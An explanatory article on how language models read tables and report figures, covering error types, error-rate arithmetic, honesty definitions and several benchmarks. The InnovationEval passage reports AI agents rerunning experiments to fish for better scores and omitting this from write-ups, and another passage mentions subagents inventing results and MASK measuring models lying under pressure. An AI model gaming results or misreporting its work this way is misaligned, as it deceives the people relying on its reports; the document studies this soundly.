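# Honesty about numbers when language models report figures from structured data

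## How a language model gets a figure from a table

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now ask them questions about personal or business numbers, like last month's sales, the share of patients over 65 or the trend in rents. Such numbers are usually kept as structured data, which is data in named fields, as in a spreadsheet, a CSV file (plain text with commas between the values), a database table or the output of a software service. The assistant's answer is a sentence containing a reported figure, a quantity that the model states as coming from the data. Honesty about numbers concerns whether the figure follows from the data and whether the reader can tell from the answer when it does not.

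The reader usually has little evidence of whether a reported figure is correct. "November revenue was $140,000" and "November revenue was $160,000" differ by one digit, and a model can write either in the same assured tone.

Take a company with six orders on its books:

| Order | Month | Region | Revenue ($ thousand) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oct | North | 40 | paid |
| 2 | Oct | South | 30 | refunded |
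| 3 | Nov | North | 50 | paid |
| 4 | Nov | North | 20 | refunded |
| 5 | Nov | South | 30 | paid |
| 6 | Nov | South | 60 | paid |

A manager asks for November revenue net of refunds. Orders 3 to 6 fall in November and order 4 was refunded, so the answer is the total of the other three, $50,000 + $30,000 + $60,000 = $140,000.

### Four steps

Even this small sum takes four steps. First, the model has to select the rows and columns the question concerns, here the revenue column in the November rows with the status "paid". Second, it has to read the values in those cells, which are 50, 30 and 60. Third, it has to compute the result, in this case by adding. Fourth, it has to write a sentence that gives the result the right name, period and unit. The column is in thousands, so 140 means $140,000.

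Selecting requires interpretation because the words "net of refunds" don't appear in the table. The model has to infer from the status column that a refunded order counts as zero. Any of the four steps can also fail on its own. A model that keeps order 4 reports 160, one that reads order 6 as 50 reports 130, one that adds incorrectly might report 150, and one that arrives at 140 may still call it revenue for the whole quarter.

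*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way, into understanding the table's layout, locating and citing values, and reasoning over them. Writing the sentence that reports the figure belongs on the list as a separate step, because a correct number with the wrong label misleads as badly as a wrong number.

Different questions rely on different steps. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) uses three levels of question: lookups, aggregations such as counts and sums, and complex calculations such as correlations. A lookup ("what was the revenue on order 5?") consists almost entirely of selecting and reading. To sum a thousand rows, the model must read all thousand values correctly and then add them correctly.

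### The table as a string of tokens

A model takes in text as tokens, short pieces that may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The tokens arrive in a single line, one after another. A table has two dimensions, so some piece of software first has to write it out as a sequence, which engineers call serialization. Markdown is the most common format according to *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), with JSON and HTML among the alternatives; HTML may keep more of the structure but uses more tokens. As CSV, the orders table begins like this:

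```
order,month,region,revenue,status
1,Oct,North,40,paid
2,Oct,South,30,refunded
```

The word "revenue" appears once, at the top of the sequence. In the line for order 6, the value 60 is between "South" and "paid", and only its position as the fourth item links it to the "revenue" header.

The effect of text order depends on the shape of the table. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, gave three small open models lookup questions on artificial tables of 256 cells. They wrote out each table twice, once row by row and once column by column with each header beside its values. On tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, the models scored 42 to 54 percentage points higher with the row-by-row version. On tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, they scored 35 to 59 points higher with the column-by-column version. The cells, question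 and answer were identical within each pair, so the whole difference came from the order of the text.

Tokenizers split numbers too. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), some model families, including Qwen, make every digit a token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for each number of one, two or three digits. Cut from the left in threes, 1284507 becomes 128, 450 and 7, which don't line up with the thousands or the millions. The same paper cites evidence that this left-to-right chunking hurts arithmetic and that single digits work better. Commas can help, presumably because they put the cuts in the right places. Some of the models in *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) did sums with formatted numbers at least as well as with plain ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model there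 with single-digit tokens, did consistently badly on formatted numbers, so tokenization alone doesn't seem to explain the results.

Selecting and reading then happen inside the network, mostly through attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) traced attention in 16 models in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*. The early layers spread attention over the whole table, the middle layers concentrate it on the cells relevant to the question, and the late layers amplify what those cells contribute. When the researchers blocked attention to the table in either the first or second quarter of the layers, accuracy fell by 44 to 65 points. On a set of 200 lookup questions, the middle layers had missed the correct cell in 74% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and 53% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Many errors therefore seem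 to arise before any arithmetic starts. The person who asked sees only the figure, 140 or 130, with no record of the cells behind it.

### Table in the input, or agent with a file

The simplest method is to put the serialized table in the model's input next to the question and let the model carry out all four steps in text. This is reasonable for six orders. Larger tables can exceed the context length, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, and the software around the model may trim the table before it reaches the model. OpenAI's *File inputs*, a page for developers, states that for a spreadsheet the service parses at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary and notes on the headers, both written by a model. If the company had 5,000 orders, a total from that input could include only a fifth of them. The page directs developers to a different tool for aggregations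 and joins.

That tool belongs to the other way of working, in which an agent handles the file. An agent is a language model running in a loop with software that can act for it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own." It makes a tool call, which is a structured request, for instance to run a piece of code. Ordinary software runs the code and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then either makes another request or writes its answer.

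For tables, the request is often a query in SQL, the standard language for questioning databases. The manager's question becomes:

```
SELECT SUM(revenue) FROM orders
WHERE month = 'Nov' AND status = 'paid';
```

The first line names the column and the operation, and the second selects the rows. The database reads the cells, adds them and returns 140, so the reading and the arithmetic no longer depend on the model. The model still chooses the conditions and writes the sentence. Python code can do the same job and much more. According to the survey *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), most systems that draw findings from tables write code in SQL or Python, and fewer have the model infer the result directly or choose from a fixed set of ready-made functions. *SleuthBench* (2026), a test of statistical analysis, gives its agents a Python tool and keeps the table out of the prompt, on the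 grounds that models alone are unreliable even at looking up a cell.

An agent can answer a question without reading the whole file. According to *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, ChatGPT looks at the first several rows to learn the column names and types, then writes code for the rest. The database agent in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) can fetch a few sample rows from each table, have a query checked and then run it. The agent may not see the whole result either. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), the system stores a large query result in a file that the agent has to open with more code. There is no real alternative with large files, and the workbooks and CSV files in *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of professional spreadsheet questions, run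 to more than 300,000 filled cells. But a sample can miss values. The first two orders show the statuses "paid" and "refunded", and if row 4,000 of a longer file read "partly refunded", a query built on that sample would leave the order out without warning.

Users cannot always tell which method an assistant used. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT writes and runs Python for "some data-analysis tasks". A file may also upload successfully but be too large or too poorly structured for complete analysis.

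### What an error rate counts

Published error rates for this kind of work range from under 1% to over 80%, and much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. Suppose a model writes the manager a short report with five figures, all net of refunds: October 40, November 140, North 90, South 90 and total 180. If it misreads order 6 as 50, November becomes 130, South becomes 80 and the total becomes 170. The error rate is one in six if researchers count the revenue cells the model read, and three in five if they count the figures it reported. If they count whole answers, the report is wrong because it contains an error. If the task was to write the report and draw a chart from it, the whole task counts as a failure, even if the chart is well labelled.

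In real data, the share of cells with errors can be much lower than the share of spreadsheets with errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects studies of spreadsheets that people built by hand with ordinary care. In 14 laboratory studies, the average error rate was 3.9% of cells. In intensive inspections of 85 working spreadsheets, 94% contained errors.

Two error rates that look alike can also measure different things. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions about Wikipedia tables. Its final answer was wrong 23% of the time. It miscited or left out table values in 14% of its responses, but 47% of those responses still ended in the right answer. For example, if the model misread order 6 as 50, November would still beat October, and a manager who asked only for the better month would get a correct reply.

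Scoring by whole task is the strictest measure. Garre and colleagues grade each attempt against about 11 criteria on average and pass it only if it meets all of them. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of 20 configurations, passed 38.3% of attempts. Because missing one criterion fails an attempt, this doesn't mean that 62% of its figures were wrong.

A simple formula connects the units. If each figure is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent of one another, then each is right with probability 1 − p and all n are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

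1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 50, this gives about 39%. Other values:

| Error rate per figure | 10 figures | 50 figures | 100 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

People underestimate how quickly small error rates add up. Panko (2008) remarks in *Thinking is Bad* that many people, told that 5% of formulas contain an error, put the chance of an error anywhere in the spreadsheet at 15% or 20%. With only ten formulas, the chance is 40%. By the same arithmetic, a model can do well on each criterion of the benchmark above and still have a low pass rate. If it met each of 11 criteria with 92% probability, it would pass only 40% of attempts.

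The formula can also estimate how often a single figure calculated from many cells will be wrong. *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (2008) applies it to the chain of cells behind a bottom line. If a model misreads 1% of cells, its total over 100 orders would be wrong about 63% of the time, ignoring errors that cancel out. Wolff and Hulsebos saw a somewhat similar pattern when they tested models with tables pasted into the prompt. As the tables grew from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, fell from 55% to 15% on sums. It showed no such decline on lookups, which need only a cell or two.

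The formula's weak assumption is that errors are independent. In the five-figure report, one misread cell made three figures wrong, and Yang and colleagues observed that a model that has made an error often repeats it, relying more on its own earlier text than on the table. When errors cluster like this, more reports are free of errors than the formula predicts, but the rest contain more errors each. Without independence, an error rate of 1% per figure means only that the chance of at least one error among 50 figures is between 1% (if all the errors fall in the same reports) and 50% (if no report has more than one).

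The error rate may also change with the length of the task. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models repeat a simple operation many times without tools, such as adding long numbers digit by digit. The data ruled out independent errors for every model and task. Accuracy stayed near perfect at first, then collapsed at lengths between 7 and 344 steps, faster than a constant error rate allows. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested some 200,000 prompts and also found that a formula assuming independent errors fits poorly. They suggest that small errors in attention build up until they cross a threshold. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives a different account, in which errors probably concentrate in a few difficult tokens. At 1% error per token,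 a passage of 100 tokens would be right only 37% of the time, yet models write coherent pages. Both accounts could be true of a sales report, where a model is much less likely to make an error copying a month's name than adding a long column of numbers.

When an agent queries a database, the length of the column hardly matters, because the database adds 6 rows or 60,000 equally well. The errors tend to share a cause. For example, if the query leaves out the condition on status, October comes out at 70 and November at 160, and in a report of fifty monthly totals, every month with a refund is wrong.

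## Wrong, unsupported and dishonest figures

An assistant asked for November revenue net of refunds can miss the right answer, $140,000, in several ways. Most of them fall under five kinds of error:

| Error | Definition | Example from the orders table |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The model states a value that differs from the cell it meant to copy | It reads order 6 as 50 and reports $130,000 |
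| Miscalculation | It reads the values correctly but gets the arithmetic wrong | It adds 50, 30 and 60 and reports $150,000 |
| Misattribution | It gives a number that exists in the data, or follows from it, as the value of a different quantity | It includes the refunded order and reports $160,000 as net revenue |
| Omission | It leaves out rows or items that the answer needed | It skips order 6 and reports $80,000 |
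| Unsupported figure | It states a quantity that the supplied data cannot establish | It adds that revenue is "up 12% on last November" |

The 12% growth figure would be correct if the company took in $125,000 net last November. But the table covers only one October and one November, so nobody can use it to confirm the figure or rule it out.

A wrong figure often doesn't show which error produced it. A model gets 130 if it reads order 6 as 50, if it reads order 3 as 40, or if it reads everything correctly but gets a sum that is 10 too low. Telling these errors apart requires provenance, the record of which cells and operations produced the figure.

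Misattribution and omission also overlap. Orders 3 and 5 do total 80, so someone could call $80,000 a real number with the wrong label. To tell the two apart, it helps to consider whether people would have a use for the number. Any sales report might include November's gross revenue of 160, but nobody would want a November total that leaves out order 6.

Calling an unsupported figure "fabricated" implies an intention that the figure alone can't show. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked numbers in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. If an agent's files didn't support a number, the paper labelled it only "not found", because the agent might have computed the value without saving it. Most of the unsupported numbers did appear in the files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

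### Errors in basketball stories

Before chat assistants existed, researchers were sorting such errors in the output of data-to-text systems, programs that turn structured data into prose. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had three paid annotators check 21 basketball stories that neural networks had written from game statistics. The stories averaged 289 words, and the annotators found 418 errors in them, about 20 per story. They marked 184 incorrect numbers, 105 incorrect names, 80 other incorrect words, 19 context errors, 6 statements that they couldn't check and 3 errors of other types. There was no majority on the remaining 21 errors.

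These categories describe what is wrong in the text, while the five kinds in the table describe how the model went wrong. An annotator would label 130, 150, 160 and 80 all as incorrect numbers, and the claim about last November as "not checkable". According to Thomson and Reiter, such statements were usually errors, because they tended to need data from earlier games that the systems didn't have. Omission has no category, and an annotator has nothing to mark when a story never mentions the top scorer.

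Misattributed figures can fall into several error categories. Suppose Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, Solomon Hill had 30 points and 6 rebounds, and the story gives Hill's numbers to Williams. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Annotators had to choose whichever needed fewer corrections, so the sentence counts as one name error. A sales report that gives South $50,000 for November is similarly ambiguous, because either the number should be $90,000 or the region should be North.

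Context errors are harder to spot. In one example, a story names the Memphis Grizzlies' leading scorer and then says Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points. Thomas played for the other team, but the reader will assume he played for Memphis. "North had a good month. Paid orders came to $140,000" misleads in the same way, because $140,000 is the correct total for the whole company, not for North.

### Four properties of a figure

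Thomson and Reiter also had to decide what counts as an error. One of their systems might correctly name a team's next opponent by luck, without any data on that game. They counted a statement as an error only if it was false in the world, because they thought this was closer to what users want. They acknowledged that others would count anything the data doesn't contain as an error. The two standards differ most on good guesses. If a file records only that the Grizzlies played at home, the game was almost certainly in Memphis, but the file doesn't contain the location.

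So truth and faithfulness to the data are separate properties, and two more matter to someone reading the answer:

- A figure is **true** if it matches the world.
- It is **faithful** if it is what the supplied data gives for the quantity named.
- It is **checkable** if a reader or a program can follow its provenance and test it.
- It is **honestly presented** if the wording gives a fair account of where the figure came from and how far to trust it.

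Some awkward cases have one property without another:

| Case | True | Faithful | Checkable | Honestly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses $140,000 without opening the file | yes | yes, by luck | no | no, if the answer implies that it looked |
| It adds correctly, but the file contains a wrong entry | no | yes | yes | yes |
| It writes "I calculated about $150,000" after a rough guess | roughly | roughly | no | no |
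| It computes several growth rates and reports only the largest | yes | yes | yes | no, if the answer hides the choice |

The lucky guess has no provenance. Anyone with the table can add up the orders and confirm that $140,000 is right, but that is no reason to trust the next figure the model produces the same way.

Suppose a clerk typed 60 for order 6 when the customer had paid $90,000. Actual net revenue was $170,000, so the model's figure of $140,000 is false, though the model is not at fault. The answer is still honest, particularly if it adds "according to the orders file". A record of the cells used would also help someone find the clerk's mistake.

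In the third case, the number is close, but the model misstates how it got it. Saying "I estimate" would make the sentence honest, even with the same number. Claiming to have run code that never ran is a more specific false statement of the same kind.

A misleading choice of growth rate is the hardest to catch. Between October and November, net revenue rose from 40 to 140 (250%), gross revenue rose from 70 to 160 (129%), and net revenue in North rose from 40 to 50 (25%). If the manager asks how sales are going and the model picks 250% because it is the most impressive, the number is correct but misleads the manager. Checking the number won't reveal the problem, because the answer leaves out the other growth rates.

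### The best of many runs

Selection misleads even more when results vary by chance. Training a neural network twice with the same method usually gives slightly different scores. Suppose a new method has no effect, and its scores follow a normal distribution around the old level with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single run is as likely to score below the old level as above it. The best of 10 runs will on average be about 1.5 points above it, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points. Each of these scores is real and would match the log file.

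*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents InnovationEval, an evaluation that gave two AI agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Both struggled and began repeating almost identical training runs. The transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a network from different points in its training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's omitted them.

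Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement, and Sol's produced a small one. After Owen and Bye allowed for Sol's slower training, its improvement was about 15% of the gain that human researchers had achieved with a method the models had never seen. Owen and Bye leave open how much of the agents' behavior was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

Agents don't always behave like this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two research projects, and seven of 11 respondents had expected the agent to cherry-pick results or massage the statistics. The researchers read the raw model calls and the code and found that the agents instead started with the more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. In five instances a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the agent in charge, which had instructions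 to double-check, caught all five. Both evaluations covered too few projects to show how common selective reporting is.

The remedy is to disclose the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. A checklist in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, includes both, and 67% of the 24 systems surveyed already disclose them. Adding "the best of 40 runs" to "a gain of 2 points" gives the reader a reason to discount the gain.

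### Why a figure sounds grounded

Readers take certain details as signs that someone has checked the data. A total of $139,870 looks calculated, while $140,000 could be a rough guess. "According to orders.csv" suggests that someone opened the file, and a citation mark suggests that the file supports the sentence. In a person's report, these details are some evidence of checking, because producing them usually takes work. A language model generates them in the same way as the rest of the sentence, and it can do so whether or not it has opened the file.

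Extra digits can show that a figure is wrong. The revenue column holds whole thousands, so a total ending in 870 must be incorrect. Extra digits also don't add support, so "up 12.4% on last November" is no better supported than "up 12%".

Extra digits help a reader check a figure, because a long number is less likely to appear in the data by chance. For this reason, Alfaqeeh and colleagues left numbers with one significant digit out of their evaluation. But finding a number in the data is still weak evidence that it means what the answer claims. In one paper they examined, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the entry that best matched the sentence was a configuration setting. The annotators judged that the number didn't belong to the result described.

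A citation can fail in the same way. If the model cites the four November cells for its $160,000, the link works and the cells add up to that amount, but the reader still has to notice that one of them is a refund. A reader who doesn't follow the link knows only that the answer has a citation.

### Whether a mistake can be dishonest

A model that misreads a cell has no evident intent to mislead anyone. Whether its answer can still be dishonest depends on the definition of honesty. On one view, honesty depends on what the speaker believes. A speaker lies by stating something they believe is false and intending the listener to accept it, while a speaker who sincerely repeats a wrong number is only mistaken. On the other view, honesty depends on wording, so an answer is dishonest if it misrepresents the grounds for what it states, whatever the speaker believed.

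Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned the belief view into a measurement in *The MASK Benchmark*. They object that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, so a model looks more honest because it knows more. They call a model inaccurate if its belief B is false, and say it lies if its statement S differs from B and it intends the receiver to believe S.

The test has about 1,500 examples, each built around a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" first gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers then ask for the same fact neutrally, three times, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) extracts the value from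 each response, and a program compares the values. The pressured statement counts as a lie if it doesn't match the belief, but not if the model evades the question or its neutral answers disagree. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one of the six types of example, "Fabricated Statistics", as testing whether a model invents or manipulates numerical data.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Among the ten whose lying rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), which shows that accuracy can rise while honesty falls. All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

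Two checks give the measurement some support. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o later, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true, and its replies matched the verdict in 84% of cases.

The same procedure would distinguish three kinds of error on the orders table. If a model answers 140 three times when asked neutrally and then writes 160 in a press release meant to impress investors, it has lied. If it misreads order 6 and gives 130 every time, it is inaccurate but honest. If it guesses and gives 130, 145 and 160, it has no belief, so none of the answers can be a lie, though each looks to the reader like a figure from the file.

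That last result is the main argument for the wording view. A manager who gets one of the three guesses cannot see the other two, or anything else that might show what the model believed. The manager has only a sentence implying that someone read the orders and added them up. If nobody did, the sentence is misleading, and whether the model believed it makes little difference to the manager. It is also uncertain whether language models have beliefs at all. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that debate and use consistent answers as a stand-in for belief.

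On the wording view, a model's honesty depends on how it describes the grounds for a figure, not on whether the figure is correct. A defender of the belief view might object that the wording view makes every confident error dishonest and so confuses honesty with accuracy again, since neither a person nor a model should need to know more about the world to be honest. But a model that opens the file, misreads one cell and reports $130,000 from "the paid November orders" has still described its grounds fairly, despite the mistake. If a model guesses $140,000 and writes "I calculated", it has misdescribed its grounds even though the figure is correct.

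It is harder to say whether a figure is dishonest or only inaccurate when the model did look at the data but used a poor method, such as adding up a large table without running code, which often failed in Wolff and Hulsebos's tests. On the belief view, a flat "the total is $4,182,000" from such a model is only inaccurate. On the wording view, the answer depends on how much reliability a bare figure implies, and people will disagree about that.

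The views divide differently on InnovationEval. The belief view requires evidence of what the models recognized, and the transcripts provide good evidence of this. But the write-ups omitted information about reruns, and MASK counts only explicit falsehoods. On the wording view, the write-ups were plainly misleading because they attributed to a method an effect that came largely from repetition.

For figures from data, the wording test is usually more practical than the belief test because it requires only the answer and a log of what the model did. The belief test requires repeated questions under controlled conditions. Intent still matters when deciding how to respond to a failure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that fabrication calls for detection and sanctions, while misattribution calls for better record-keeping, such as inserting values from result files so that the agent doesn't retype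 them.

### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. It announced the current version on October 29, 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is organized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

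Each of the three verbs applies to the orders table. A model that knows only this October's and November's figures shouldn't compare them with last year's. If it is uncertain whether "net of refunds" covers partial refunds, it should say so. It should write "I calculated" only if it did, because honesty covers the model's description of its own work as well as the figure.

An earlier update, on August 18, had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). For example, a manager might ask why revenue fell in November when it actually rose. An assistant that gave a reason for the fall would make the error worse.

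These rules are aims. Guo and Wolfe (2026), introducing OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec, call the Spec "a north star" toward which the company keeps adjusting its systems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the examples in the new version have obvious answers, and so teach neither the model nor the reader what to do in difficult cases.

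## Values misread from a table the model can see

If the manager pastes the six orders into a chat, the model has every value it needs in its input, but it can still misreport order 6 as 50. Yang and colleagues call this a data referencing error and counted such errors in the responses of nine open models, most of them small, on table tasks.

One classification divides the errors into two types, incorrect citation and omitted information. An incorrect citation gives a value that doesn't match the table, whether the model miscopied it, took it from the wrong row or column, or made it up. This type covers misreadings and some misattributions. In one example, a model that needed the name of an award gave the entry from the organization column instead. Omitted information means that the response leaves out part of a set it needed, as when a model wrote out every row of a table except the one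 for October 23.

A judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared each response with the table. Reasoning models write at length and often restart with the word "Wait", so the researchers split the responses at those points and had the judge assess one piece at a time. They also gave the judge the correct answer, because without it the judge tended to accept the response. In one medal table, the Soviet Union's 7 golds appeared between asterisks, and a model reported them as 7 silvers. The judge missed this error until it was given the correct answer (Sweden, with 4 silvers). Three annotators checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found 92.67% of them correct on average.

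### How often it happens

The rates for Qwen3-8B, the model they studied most closely, depend heavily on the task:

| Task | Responses with at least one error | Of those, right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions (questions on Wikipedia tables) | 14.04% | 46.89% |
| TableBench (fact checking and numerical questions) | 10.55% | 13.43% |
| FinQA (calculations from financial reports) | 33.57% | 56.88% |
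| SciTab (is a scientific claim true or false?) | 14.06% | 65.57% |
| ToTTo (describe part of a table in words) | 18.45% | not scored |

On WikiTableQuestions, the share of flawed responses ranged from 5.71% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to 46.48% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which the researchers ran in a compressed version. Within the Qwen3 family, the share fell as the models got larger, from 35.52% with 1.7 billion parameters to 14.04% with 8 billion.

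The judge's mistakes matter when rates are this low, and they make the lowest rates the least certain. A judge that wrongly flagged 7% of clean responses would give a perfect model a worse score than gpt-oss-20b got, so its false-alarm rate must be below 7%. But the 92.67% figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors.

Many answers don't depend on the exact value, as in the earlier comparison of October and November, so a response that misreads a value can still reach the correct answer. This happened most often on SciTab, where the answer is only true or false. In one case the model copied a score of 0.714 as 0.704, but the rival method's score of 0.763 was higher than both. On TableBench, few answers were still correct after an error, probably because more of the values are used in calculations. The FinQA result is harder to explain, since its questions also involve calculation.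 The model may have misquoted values that it never used, or corrected itself later.

The published rates imply that about 33% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on WikiTableQuestions contained a referencing error, compared with about 9% of its right answers. The other two-thirds of the wrong answers had other causes, such as mistakes in arithmetic or in understanding the question.

### Asking for care, and checking instead

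When the researchers added an instruction to use only the table and not to "omit, miscite, or fabricate information", the share of flawed responses fell from 14.04% to 12.50%, or about 67 fewer among 4,344 questions. Accuracy barely changed, going from 77.14% to 77.51%.

An instruction helps most when a model has misunderstood what someone wants. Qwen3-8B already copied most values correctly and often rechecked its work, so its errors look more like lapses in finding the right cell, which a request for care does little to prevent. Training on table questions didn't prevent such errors either. Table-R1-Zero-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this training, answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the original, but its share of flawed responses was slightly higher, at 19.29% against 17.56%.

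As expected of lapses, a model can make an error on one attempt and not on the next. When Qwen3-8B answered each of 4,344 questions eight times, 1,509 of the questions (35%) got some responses with errors and some without. If the errors had been spread randomly across all responses, about 70% of the questions would have had such a mixture, so some tables are clearly harder to read than others.

This variation makes it possible to check the responses and keep the better ones. Yang and colleagues used the judge as a critic, a model that looks for errors in another model's response, and tried two methods:

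- **Filtering.** The model answers eight times and the critic keeps the responses with the fewest referencing errors. On the 1,509 mixed questions, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 64.59% to 70.44%. Simply taking the most common of the eight answers did about as well (70.84%), and taking the most common answer after filtering did best (73.49%).
- **Resampling.** The critic reads the response piece by piece, and the model rewrites any piece that fails, up to eight times, before it goes on. Over all the WikiTableQuestions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 77.14% to 78.94%. The largest gain was on TableBench, where Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model, went from 54.77% to 66.73%.

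These gains are an upper bound because the critic was given the correct answer, which users wouldn't have in practice. The researchers therefore trained a critic with 4 billion parameters to work without it. With this critic, resampling cut Qwen3-8B's flawed responses from 14.04% to 10.08% and raised its accuracy to 78.25%. This was a larger improvement than the instruction produced, but about one response in ten still contained an error.

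### Hidden figures in annual reports

Company reports are a harder test because the right cell may be in any of a dozen or more tables. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took the annual reports of 453 large US companies and removed one number at a time from management's discussion of results. The model had to restore the number using the sentence with the gap, the sentences on either side and the report's tables, about 19 per report. The equivalent for the orders table would be "November revenue net of refunds was ____", with $140,000 as the missing figure.

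The method needs no one to write questions, because the company has already supplied the answers. It does need figures that really follow from the tables. The researchers kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that a reader could work it out, which left 2,406 numbers. They sorted these into four scenarios:

- direct lookup, where the answer is in a single cell
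- comparative calculation, such as the growth of one quantity between two years
- bivariate calculation, which combines two quantities, as a profit margin does
- multivariate calculation, with three or more quantities or several steps.

Scoring allowed for rounding and for different ways of writing the same amount. Results for six of the 16 models:

| Model | Whole answer right | Number right | Unit right | Direct lookups right |
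|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6% | 95.8% | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 97.8% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 70.0% | 71.9% | 92.1% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0% | 40.9% | 42.5% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 27.1% |

The best models may have been close to the highest possible score. In a pilot with 1,124 numbers, all three models labeled 287 as answerable, but financial experts judged 11 of those unanswerable. If the main set has the same error rate, nearly 4% of its gaps have no answer in the tables, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 4.4%. The filter also favors the three models used for filtering, because it removed any number that one of them labeled unanswerable.

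Llama 3.3 70B often found the right number but left out its scale, writing "$150" for $150 million, so some of its failures weren't misreadings. Correcting that error alone would raise its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. It also gave the right unit in 95% of the pilot answers but only 43% of the main ones, which suggests that the format of its answers lowered its score too.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that complexity matters most. GPT-4.1's results fit this well, since its score fell from 91.1% on direct lookups to 77.8% on bivariate calculations and 3 out of 10 on multivariate ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher on bivariate calculations (96.3%) than on lookups, which doesn't fit their conclusion.

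One of the hardest gaps concerned a fund that had bought 90% of a venture, which then bought a shopping center for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the price and answered $55.9 million. But the venture had borrowed much of the money. A table gave one investor's share of the debt, $7.2 million for an 18.1% stake, so the total debt was nearly $40 million and the fund had paid about $20.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out. The other two models went wrong because they didn't use the table. They misread no cells and made no arithmetic errors, and a reader would have had trouble telling their answer from the right one.

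### Why models misread

To explain misread values, Yang and colleagues point to dense tables with many rows and columns that look alike. In a lookup experiment by Ma and colleagues, most wrong answers were real cells from the table, and the layout of the text determined which ones. With 4 rows and 64 columns written out row by row, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B answered from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4% of the time. With 64 rows and 4 columns written out column by column, it got the column right 77% of the time and the row 7%. The model usually found the row or column that the text kept together but lost its place in the other direction. All the values in these tables were different, so the experiment is better evidence that the model loses its place than that it confuses similar entries.

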